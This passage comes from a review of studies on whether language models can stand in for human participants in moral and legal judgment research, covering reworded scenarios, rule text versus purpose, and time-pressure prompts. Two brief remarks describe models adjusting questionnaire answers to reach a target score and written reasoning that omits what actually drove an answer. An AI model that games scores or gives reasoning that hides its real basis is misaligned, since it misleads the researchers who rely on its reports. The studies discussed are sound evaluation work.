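The title comes from an early attempt in which models invented their own jurors, including Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ. For the main comparison, Harrington and Stillwell instead gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of each real participant and asked for that person's rating.

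| Respondent | Average size of error | Average error with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that none of the models can reproduce jurors' reasoning, partly because all three had larger errors than people. But the human figure of 2.03 is the typical distance between a juror and the average juror. The models had a harder task, which was to predict individuals. If ratings follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people differ by about √2 times that distance:

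2.03 × √2 ≈ 2.87.

A model that copied the whole range of human opinion perfectly, but couldn't tell which juror held which view, would therefore have an average error of about 2.87. GPT-4.1's error was lower, and Gemini 2.5's was close. A model that gave every juror the human average would have an average error of 2.03, matching the human figure but showing none of the disagreement of a real jury. The ratings may not follow a bell curve exactly, but we can't conclude from the size of the errors alone that GPT-4.1 simulates jurors badly.

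The signed errors are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the confession 2.34 points less incriminating than people did, and its error was almost the same in every income group, between −2.24 and −2.41. This looks more like a general tendency to underrate how incriminating the confession was than a set of stereotypes about rich and poor jurors. Arbel's definition would not detect a constant shift, because Claude could have underrated all four versions of the confession and still ranked them as people did.

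GPT-4.1's average error was almost zero, but this could be because ratings that were too high for one version and too low for another cancelled out. The law here depends on the differences between versions, because courts have to decide which wordings are so incriminating that jurors couldn't disregard them. The averages don't show whether any of the models responded to those differences as jurors did.

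Harrington and Stillwell also fine-tuned an open model on their participants' answers, which made its ratings considerably more accurate. This suggests that training can correct at least some of the errors, but it requires answers from hundreds of real jurors. A tuned model would also need testing on different evidence, since it could learn how people rate these four confessions without learning how they judge evidence in general.

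## Reworded moral scenarios: does agreement survive a change of meaning?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the strongest early evidence for the close-match hypothesis. GPT-3.5 rated 464 short moral scenarios that people had rated in earlier studies. In typical examples, someone whips a pony for breaking loose or tries to find the owner of an expensive briefcase. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

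Dillion and colleagues considered whether and when models might replace human participants in psychology, and listed caveats. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 with human moral judgments made the idea look practical, at least for some questions. But GPT-3.5 was much worse at reproducing the effects of experiments than at predicting which acts people condemn. It reproduced only three of the eight original findings that Park and colleagues could analyse.

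### The memorisation account

Some of the 464 scenarios date from 2015, long before GPT-3.5 was trained, so memorisation could explain the match. The model might have stored particular scenarios and people's verdicts on them. Or it might have been trained on so many similar sentences that familiar wording is enough to produce the usual verdict.

The second possibility is hard to distinguish from learning morality, because people also learn from examples. The difference should show up when a sentence looks like a familiar one but means something else. Someone who understands the new sentence will change their verdict, whereas a model relying on familiar wording will keep the old one.

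*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall items from four widely used questionnaires, understood how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. This makes memorisation a plausible explanation for the 0.95 but does not show that it was the cause, because standard questionnaires appear online far more often than most moral vignettes do.

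### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which reviews evidence for and against simulated participants, cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues (2025) that tested whether models still agree with people when a scenario's meaning changes. They took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. In one original scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. The second version changes "shame" to "shave".

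The 374 Americans in the final sample each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Schröder and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70b and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. They queried the models ten times for each scenario. These are some of the average ratings:

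| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Takes a shortcut → runs on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

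Rewording changed the sign of people's average rating in eight of the 30 scenarios, but never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's. The model rated running in a marathon to win as almost the worst thing a person could do, apparently because the sentence resembled one about cheating.

The next table shows the results for all 30 scenarios. The "old ratings" column gives the correlation between each respondent's ratings of the original scenarios and people's ratings of the reworded ones.

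| Respondent | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Old ratings with people's new ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the new sentences predicted people's new ratings barely better than its ratings of the old sentences did (0.53 against 0.52). For the two larger models, ratings of the new sentences were slightly better predictors. Centaur did about as well as the model it was built from, so training on human answers made little difference.

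The near-perfect correlations on the 30 original scenarios are also less impressive than they seem, because a model only had to distinguish good acts from bad ones to achieve them, which it can often do from a few key words. People's average ratings form two clusters, with 16 good acts at around 3, 14 bad ones at around −2.7, and none between −1.9 and 2.3. A respondent who gave every good act one rating and every bad act a lower one would correlate with these averages at 0.99.

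### How far the result goes

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning, and that they do not simulate human psychology. The evidence is strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini but weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings of the reworded scenarios still correlated significantly with people's. Ratings of the original and reworded scenarios were more strongly correlated for Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) than for people (0.54), but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate regression did find that rewording affected both models' ratings differently from people's.

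One of Schröder and colleagues' examples also supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They cite the traps as a distinction that models overlook, but GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 2.37 points when the cats became rats, more than half the human change of 4.02. Its average rating moved in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 scenarios, which would count as alignment under Arbel's definition from the previous section. However, nearly all the model's original ratings were close to the ends of the scale, so most could only move towards the middle, which is also where people's ratings moved.

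Some of the new sentences are very odd, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten and another in which someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than the originals, with average standard deviations of 2.23 and 1.58 respectively. An average rating near zero may therefore mean that people were divided or puzzled, and a model that doesn't match it hasn't necessarily misunderstood the sentence. But roughly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are fairly precise and sampling error can't explain the low correlations.

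The prompt may have made the models look worse. It included example scenarios with ratings, as Dillion and colleagues' prompt did, and these could encourage a model to match new sentences to familiar ones. A model might also read "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions warned both models and people that surprising words were not errors.

The experiment can't show whether the models remembered these scenarios. A model that had never seen the marathon sentence could make the same mistake by relying on "marathon" and "in order to win" and guessing the rest. Researchers could test this with newly written scenarios, each paired with a similarly worded version that means something different. If models also confused those pairs, the cause would be shallow reading rather than memory of the test.

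### New scenarios and newer models

No published study seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on these 30 pairs. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest. It tested 14 small open models on new pairs of short phrases that differed by one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators said which version of each was better, and the models' answers tended to favour the version the annotators preferred.

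Changing a few words can therefore move even a small model's verdict in the right direction. But this test was easier than Schröder and colleagues' in two ways. A model only had to prefer one version to the other, by any margin. Also, in a pair like the one about the child, the changed word is itself kind or cruel, whereas Schröder and colleagues often put a harmless word into a sentence that otherwise sounds bad.

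*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the memorisation account with car crashes. It began with a published experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read that either the human driver or the automated system of a partly automated car had caused a death. On a ten-point scale, participants rated blame at 7.42 for the driver and 7.92 for the system and its manufacturer. GPT-4 showed the same bias, with ratings of 8.30 and 9.01, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Chu and colleagues then wrote a new crash scenario that was unlikely to be in the training data. This time GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a new group of people all judged the machine more harshly.

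GPT-3.5 showed the bias on the new scenario but not on the old one, the opposite of what we would expect if memory of the published materials had produced it. The bias may still come from a general suspicion of driverless cars in the models' training text. Chu and colleagues suggest that it could have different causes in people and in models.

Recognising an experiment doesn't guarantee a human-like result either. After asking models to identify Knobe's study, Liu and colleagues asked them to identify the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised the game in 95 per cent of runs and GPT OSS 120b in 65 per cent, but their agreement with human conclusions was only 0.29 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

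The same seems to hold for changes of opinion. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether six models, given information about real participants, could predict how each person's view would change after reading three online comments. The predictions often differed significantly from the actual changes. The comments were public, so the models may have seen them in training along with people's reactions, which should have helped.

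Memory does seem to matter for other effects. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), based on 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments, reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases, the model may be reproducing a result from its training data. These studies suggest that memorisation explains some matches but can't be the general explanation, because models sometimes match people on new material and sometimes fail to match them on familiar material.

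### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A respondent with conceptual competence should react to morally relevant changes and ignore the others. The rewording experiment and an earlier study both test whether respondents react to relevant changes. In the earlier study, Sauter and Schirmer added benefits, vivid suffering or family ties to moral dilemmas.

GPT-4o-mini, which changed least in the rewording experiment, did respond to these additions. It agreed with people on 65 per cent of the unaltered dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with theirs at between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the type of change. OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the unaltered dilemmas, yet its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.61 when the text described suffering. These figures are rough because the human survey had only 20 scenarios, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be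 significant. GPT-4o-mini may have done better here than in the rewording experiment partly because Sauter and Schirmer's changes state the morally relevant fact outright, while a reader of the reworded scenarios has to work out why shaving an elder is different from shaming him.

Models also react to things they should ignore. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional material with no bearing on the case shifted some models' judgments by 30 per cent or more, even when the case had a fairly clear answer. Irrelevant circumstances also affect human moral judgment, so this alone is not a departure from human psychology.

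The effect of option labels is harder to excuse. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that had given models the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent decides who should die. Takemoto had found that models largely shared some human preferences, such as saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

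Oh and Demberg first repeated the study with Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios, and got almost identical results. They then changed the presentation in three ways:

- They swapped the labels, so that the first scenario became "Case 2" and the second "Case 1".
- They kept the labels in order and swapped the scenarios.
- They replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

None of these changes affects who lives or dies. But with the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. When the first two labels were swapped, it strongly favoured "Case 1" regardless of what that case described.

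A habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unbalanced. For example, if option (B) saves the younger group in 70 per cent of the scenarios and the older group in 30 per cent, a model that always answers (B) will seem to favour the young by 40 percentage points. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in Takemoto's scenarios. When they generated a balanced set, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several of the dimensions.

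They conclude that the models can't reason adequately about such dilemmas, partly because the same models did well on cases where values didn't conflict, however those cases were presented. A more cautious conclusion is that the original format didn't measure moral preferences. A model could have a weak preference that is hidden by a strong habit of picking a particular label. Researchers usually address this by varying the labels and the order and averaging the answers, as Sauter and Schirmer did with three question formats, two orders and ten repetitions. But averaging can also mislead, because a model that always picks (B) will seem to choose each action half the time, just like one that weighs the two actions equally. Researchers should therefore report how often the answer changed with the format as well as the average.

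Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that pessimistic results often come from how researchers elicit and score answers. They used a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, open-ended answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68 and 71 per cent against these lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists instead, their lists covered 88 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points.

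This is a fair warning against treating one poor score as the limit of what a model can do, and it applies to the prompt that Schröder and colleagues used. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 per cent on the same task, so the task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. The task also tests whether a model can list the considerations that could matter in a dilemma, while the rewordings test whether it notices that one of them has changed.

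### Whether models can replace participants

In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied to Dillion and colleagues that human participants are indispensable. One of their concerns, as Chu and colleagues describe it, is that the models may already have seen the human judgments they seem to predict. The experiment by Schröder and colleagues adds a practical concern, because researchers usually want to study new materials, and agreement fell on those. They would still use models to brainstorm, pilot a study or refine its wording, but not as participants.

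Defenders can reply that an imperfect substitute may still be useful if researchers know how to correct its errors. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* describes two studies that support this. Hewitt and colleagues accurately predicted experimental effects after scaling down the models' estimates, which were too large. Lutz and colleagues found that some models could approximate the range of human answers when given careful prompts and matched demographic details, though minor formatting changes could alter the results dramatically.

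A correction of this kind works only if the model's errors on new questions resemble its errors on old ones. In the rewording experiment, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was typically about 0.9 points from people's on the original scenarios but about 2.8 points away on the reworded ones. A researcher who had checked the model against people on the first set would have badly underestimated its errors on the second. Checking every new set against people would solve this, but it would use up much of the time and money the model was supposed to save. Substituting the model for people is therefore easiest to justify when a small human sample can validate a much larger set of closely similar questions.

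In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who rely on AI may gradually favour the questions it can help with and mistake those for all the questions worth asking. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove this risk, because psychologists who used models as participants would still have a reason to choose short written scenarios over experiments in which people face a real temptation or have to look at the person they are judging.

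## Applying rules: text, purpose and unfamiliar cases

Mary wants to keep her apartment clean, so she announces that nobody may wear shoes inside. One guest walks in wearing brand new shoes, and another walks in barefoot with very dirty feet. The first guest breaks the wording of the rule, or its text, but leaves the floor clean. The second obeys the text but defeats the rule's purpose. Researchers call these text-only and purpose-only violations, and use people's answers about them to work out how much text and purpose each matter.

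Two easier cases complete the design. A guest in dirty boots violates both the rule's text and its purpose, and a guest with clean bare feet violates neither. The effect of text is the average difference in ratings between guests who violate the text and those who don't. The effect of purpose is the corresponding difference between guests who dirty the floor and those who don't.

Courts face such conflicts too. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) begins with an Irish case about a law that required a year's "continuous residence" before someone could apply for citizenship. In 2019 the High Court consulted a dictionary and concluded that even a day trip abroad would interrupt that residence. The Court of Appeal called this reading too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel.

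### Why people go beyond the text

People might look beyond a rule's text because they defer to whoever made the rule and ask what that person wanted. Or they might disapprove of what someone did and call it a violation for that reason. Flanagan and colleagues separated these explanations by giving some rules bad purposes. In one story, a family forbids touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to protect its racial purity. The participants were the 127 law students whose answers Almeida and colleagues later compared with models'. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had violated the rule:

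| Case | Good purpose | Bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither violated | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Text only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Both violated | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Defeating a good purpose raised the ratings by 2.02 points on average, while defeating a bad one raised them by only 0.35 points, which could be chance. If people were simply deferring to the rule-maker, the two figures should be similar.

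The students also rated whether each person had done "a bad thing". Once the analysis controlled for these ratings, whether the purpose was good or bad no longer made a significant difference. This is what one would expect if a good purpose matters because people disapprove of defeating it. However, the students gave these ratings at the end, so calling an act a violation could also have made them disapprove of it more.

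A second experiment avoided this problem by varying how blameworthy the person was while keeping the rule and the violation the same. In one story, a dog owner breaks a restaurant's ban on dogs and either treats the dog well or carries it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. The dog's comfort is irrelevant to the ban's text and purpose. Across four such stories, text-only violations received an average rating of 4.37 when the person was blameworthy and 2.60 otherwise. The gap was smaller, 4.74 against 4.06, in a third experiment that let people express moral disapproval separately.

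People also give a purpose more weight when they could have guessed it from the text. Keeping the floor clean is an obvious reason to ban shoes, and reducing noise is a less obvious one. When the purposes were obvious, people rated purpose-only violations slightly higher than text-only ones (about 2.8 versus 2.6 on a four-point scale). When the purposes were obscure, people rated text-only violations higher (3.3 versus 2.6). It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose.

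Finally, Flanagan and colleagues tested whether people judge differently in a hurry. Some of the 359 participants had to answer within four seconds, while the others had to wait at least 15. The share who said that a text-only violation broke the rule rose from 52 per cent under time pressure to 67 per cent after the delay. For purpose-only violations, it fell from 43 to 26 per cent. The researchers conclude that the first reaction is a moral one and that reflection brings people closer to the text. The delayed group also saw the story again and had to explain their answers in writing, so the extra time may not be the only cause.

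### A close match with a different pattern underneath

Almeida and colleagues gave the stories with good and bad purposes to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's averages correlated with the students' at 0.92, and the other models' correlations were moderate to high. The correct-answer effect, which appeared in many of the other experiments, was nearly absent here. The standard deviation within conditions averaged 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people. All four models also gave more weight to good purposes than to bad ones.

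Ratings of whether someone had done a bad thing accounted for this effect in people and Gemini Pro, but not in GPT-4 or Claude 2.1. Even among acts that GPT-4 rated equally bad, it gave a good purpose more weight than a bad one. The purpose's morality seems to affect people's judgments through disapproval, whereas in GPT-4 the two seem to affect the judgment separately, which Almeida and colleagues take as some support for the sui generis hypothesis.

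As with the motion-detector stories about causation, GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people but failed a test of the human explanation. The evidence is weaker here. A single rating may capture a model's moral evaluation poorly, and whatever the rating misses would look like a separate effect of the purpose. The researchers also had to discard 147 of Claude 2.1's 400 ratings.

### Whether a bicycle is a vehicle

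The shoe rule is simple because everyone knows what a shoe is. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart proposed a harder example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles. Courts often try to settle such questions by asking what a word ordinarily means.

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tested whether a language model could supply evidence of ordinary meaning. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times about each of 25 objects and compared its answers with a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. They wanted to know how much people would disagree, and they chose this model over GPT-4 because they feared that a more accurate model would give less varied answers. The project took 42,500 requests and cost about fifty dollars.

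In the survey, 67 per cent of people said that a bicycle is a vehicle, while the model answered yes in every run. It gave the same answer in every run for 14 of the 25 objects, and it classified a drone as a vehicle in more than 85 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent of people. Asking the model to define "vehicle" first made its answers even more uniform. Asking it to estimate the percentage of people who had said yes pushed nearly all the averages towards the middle. Its answers were closest to people's when the prompt asked how many people had said yes and offered seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". With this prompt, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .28).

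That is a weak test of agreement because it compares the overall distribution of the 25 percentages and ignores which object each one belongs to. A model that swapped the figures for bicycles and crutches would do equally well. The human figures are also less precise than the survey's total of 2,835 participants implies. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/73, which suggests that only 73 people judged each object. For the bicycle, that gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Engel and McAdams could pick the best of four prompts only because they already had the human answers. A lawyer asking about a new word would not know which prompt to trust, and the researchers partly warn of this when they stress that three plausible prompts failed.

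They then used the successful prompt to tell the model which rule the word came from. A bicycle scored 70 out of 100 under a law against driving under the influence and 82 under a law that increased the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle. Giving the model different purposes for the park rule, such as preventing accidents or protecting the grass, also made little difference. For each object, no difference between any two purposes was significant at the 5 per cent level.

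This need not conflict with the strong effect of purpose in the other experiments, because Engel and McAdams asked mainly what a word covers, while Flanagan and colleagues asked whether someone broke a rule. For example, a guide dog is still a dog even if letting it into the restaurant does no harm. Engel and McAdams had no human answers about these purposes, so their results can't show whether purpose would have affected people more than it affected the model.

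### Stories written after training

Memorisation could explain the high correlations on rule-breaking, since the stories were online before developers trained the models. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new stories for four old rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the original restaurant story, a blind man's guide dog violates only the rule's text, while a naughty pet monkey violates only its purpose. The new story replaces them with a disabled man's service dog and a squawking parrot.

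The researchers gave the stories to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, running each model 240 times. Each person or run rated all 16 cases, in either the old stories or the new ones. The models' training data ended in May 2024 at the latest, before the new stories existed.

Both text and purpose had clear effects in people and in all four models. The researchers had tried to match the old and new stories exactly, and had predicted that people would respond to both sets in the same way. But the effect of text on people was smaller in the new stories (2.78 points) than in the old ones (3.08). It was also smaller in every model, ranging from about 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories and from about 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones.

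Memorisation does not easily explain this result. A model that had stored people's answers to the old stories might repeat them for the new ones, or it might fail to recognise the new stories and answer erratically. In neither case would we expect its answers to shift in the same way as people's. Nobody had yet published people's answers to the new stories, and even the researchers had not noticed whatever feature of the stories caused the shift.

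The effect of purpose grew in all four models when the stories were unfamiliar, from between 1.7 and 2.6 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. If effects shrank in unfamiliar stories because models answered less confidently, this one should have shrunk too. The new wording may have made the purpose more prominent. For instance, a squawking parrot disturbs diners more obviously than a naughty monkey. Nunes and colleagues did not identify the cause.

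The shift in people, however, was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just significant (p = .036). The four models all shifted in the same direction, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If all four were bound to shift together, they would match people half the time by chance.

The new stories were also only partly new. Legal scholars have written about vehicles in the park for decades, and the new cases kept the structure of the old ones. The result counts against rote recall of particular items, but a model could still have learned from many discussions of such rules that guide dogs are usually an exception, much as people presumably learn it.

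The design complements the rewording experiment by Schröder and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini often missed changes in meaning when most of the words stayed the same. Nunes and colleagues instead changed the words while preserving the meaning, and the models' judgments mostly stayed the same. This second test would be easier for a model that relied on familiar wording, though not trivial, because the cases within each story also resemble one another and call for different answers.

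### Matching the human spread

To calibrate each model's temperature to the human spread, as described earlier, Nunes and colleagues collected ten responses to the old stories at each setting *T* and chose the one with the smallest error:

error(*T*) = average over conditions of [*SD* (model at *T*) − *SD* (people)]²

Squaring penalises a temperature that is far off in a few conditions more than one that is slightly off in all of them. A standard deviation based on ten responses is imprecise, so the chosen settings are approximate.

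Calibration only partly worked. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, whose spread of answers did not differ significantly from people's, had average standard deviations about 40 per cent lower (0.70 against 1.16). In some conditions, some models gave the same answer every time.

The temperature formula shows why a higher setting may not help much. Suppose a model favours one answer over another by 1,000 to one at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.8, the setting chosen for GPT-4o, reduces the odds to 1,000^(1/1.8), or about 46 to one. The model would still give the favoured answer about 98 per cent of the time. A temperature high enough to produce real disagreement here could make the answers to less clear-cut cases nearly random.

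Researchers can't adjust temperature in some newer models, and developers advise against it in others. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, Nunes and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning instead. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human spread most closely with reasoning turned off, and GPT-5 Mini did so with reasoning set to minimal.

### Reversed scales and different instructions

A model could also match people because of a quirk of the prompt. If it tended to pick 6 or 7 whenever someone broke a rule's text, its answers would resemble people's on a scale where 7 means "strongly agree". Nunes and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree". They also used four system prompts, two of which gave no instructions about the form of the answer.

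The models this time were Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3, the kind of smaller or cheaper models that courts and companies might use in bulk. The researchers calculated each model's correlation with people for every combination of prompt, scale and set of stories. The median was about 0.91 and the lowest, from GPT-5 Mini, was 0.775. Text and purpose had the expected effects under every prompt and on both scales, although the sizes of those effects varied.

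This result is much better than GPT-3.5's with reordered answers, when it chose whichever praise option came last. A model that followed the numbers and ignored their labels would have reversed its judgments. But high correlations are easy to reach here too, because the four case types differ greatly.

All four models' answers correlated more strongly with people's on the new stories than on the old ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had memorised the old stories. The new stories were online by the time of this experiment, so some models' training data might have included them. That can't explain the result for GPT-5 Mini, whose training data ended in May 2024.

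### Telling a model to hurry

Nunes and colleagues use time pressure as their main example of how conceptual competence (responding to relevant features and ignoring irrelevant ones) can differ from similarity to people. They added a reminder to each story that the respondent had only four seconds to answer or had to reflect for 15 seconds. This doesn't change how much processing a model does if it answers with a single token. A model that had memorised the published experiment should rely more on purpose when told to hurry and more on text when told to wait, as people do. A competent model should ignore the reminder, because it has no bearing on whether the guest broke the rule, and would then match people less closely.

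GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant effect of the reminder. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did react, but neither matched the whole human pattern. The table gives the percentage of answers that called each case a violation:

| Respondent | Text only, 4 seconds | Text only, 15 seconds | Purpose only, 4 seconds | Purpose only, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 67 | 43 | 26 |
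| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 70 | 46 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 98 | 18 | 24 |

Gemini and Claude both judged violations of only a rule's text more strictly when told to wait, as people did. For violations of only a rule's purpose, Gemini's answers barely changed, and Claude's moved in the opposite direction from people's.

The researchers expected the newer models to ignore the reminder too, but all four reacted to it. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, giving more weight to text and less to purpose when told to wait. Unlike people, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to purpose when told to wait. The reminder's effects were less stable than those of text and purpose. When the researchers divided the data by prompt and by scale, text and purpose mattered in all six subsets for every model. The reminder changed the effect of text in four of the six subsets for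 Claude 4.5 Haiku and had a detectable effect of any kind in only two for Qwen 3.

Two features of the procedure make the reactions harder to interpret. Because of a coding mistake, runs with the 15-second reminder covered eight stories and runs with the four-second reminder covered four, the reverse of the original human experiment. Nunes and colleagues doubt that this affected the results, but some of the differences could come from the length of the run. Also, two of the prompts for the newer models did not ask for only a number, so a model told to reflect could have written more before answering and thereby done more computation.

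### Changing how much a model reasons

Users can now set how much some models reason before answering, which changes the computation itself. Nunes and colleagues removed the reminders about time and ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 60 runs at each level.

Three of the five models showed no significant change across effort levels. GPT-OSS called more cases violations at low effort than at medium or high. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high. People, by contrast, relied more on text after a delay. If this small effect in Claude Sonnet 5 is real, extra reasoning in the model works differently from extra time in people, who may use that time to hold back a moral reaction.

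Nunes and colleagues conclude that most of the models apply the concept of a rule fluently, without needing to reason step by step, and that people seem to do the same. The results fit that view, but a higher effort setting doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only three of 24 responses at high effort. If the model hardly reasoned at any setting, the similarity of its answers across settings can't be used to judge the effect of more reasoning.

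The reasoning records that the researchers were able to obtain tended to discuss the rule's text, even when someone had violated only its purpose. Few mentioned the purpose, although it clearly affected the models' judgments. The sample was small, but this is another sign that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influences its answer.

### What would have counted against competence

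Some of these experiments were real tests of competence because the models could have failed them. If the models had ignored purpose in the new stories, or chosen the same numbers on the reversed scale, it would have been hard to argue that they grasped the concept, but they did neither.

The time-pressure experiments are more of a problem. Nunes and colleagues treat GPT-4o's and Llama 3.2's lack of reaction as a sign of competence. They accept that the human-like reactions of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash raise concerns about memorisation, so one possible result did count against the models. But they treat reactions unlike those of people, such as Claude 3 Opus's, mainly as evidence against memorisation. By their own definition, a competent model ignores irrelevant features, and the six of eight models that reacted to the reminder failed to do so, whichever way their answers moved.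 Ruling out memorisation doesn't establish competence, because stray phrases can also sway a model for reasons unrelated to either.

Nunes and colleagues could answer that competence comes in degrees. Text and purpose had large, stable effects, while the reminder's effects varied with the prompt and were often small. A person who understands a rule may also be swayed a little by how someone asks about it. This position is reasonable, but it requires setting a threshold in advance for how much influence an irrelevant feature may have.

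The human-like reactions may also be weaker evidence against the model's competence than they seem. Some of the prompts told the model that it was a participant in a psychological study, so it might have tried to answer as a hurried participant would, which requires some knowledge of how people judge under pressure. Researchers could separate the two tasks by asking a model for its own judgment in one condition and for a prediction of how someone with four seconds would answer in another. If the time limit changed the model's predictions but not its own judgments, the two results together would be much stronger evidence of competence than either alone.

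It is also hard to decide which features are relevant. Nunes and colleagues count text and purpose as relevant, in large part because of experiments on people. But people's judgments of rule-breaking also depend on whether the purpose was good and whether a dog's owner was cruel. A model that ignored those features would be missing part of the ordinary concept of a rule if they belong to it, but would be applying the concept better than people do if they are distortions. The experiments don't show which is true, and legal philosophers disagree. A strict textualist would even say that people and models are both wrong to blame the guest with dirty feet for breaking a rule about shoes.

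## Hindsight, omission and question wording: when a mismatch might be an improvement

Legal philosophers disagree about whether people are wrong to look beyond a rule's text, but hindsight bias has fewer defenders. Suppose John and Paul drive home equally drunk, and John hits a pedestrian while Paul gets home safely. People tend to judge John more harshly, partly because the accident seems more likely once they know it happened. A model that judged the two drivers alike would match people less closely, but many would call it the better judge.

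### Judging a risk after the outcome

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Kneer and Skoczeń also wrote the story about the flooded strawberry farm. In one experiment, participants estimated the risk before they knew the ending. They then learned either that nothing bad had happened or that someone had been harmed, and answered six questions. The two probability questions were about how likely the harm had been and whether the person in the story had good reason to think it wouldn't happen. The other four were about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

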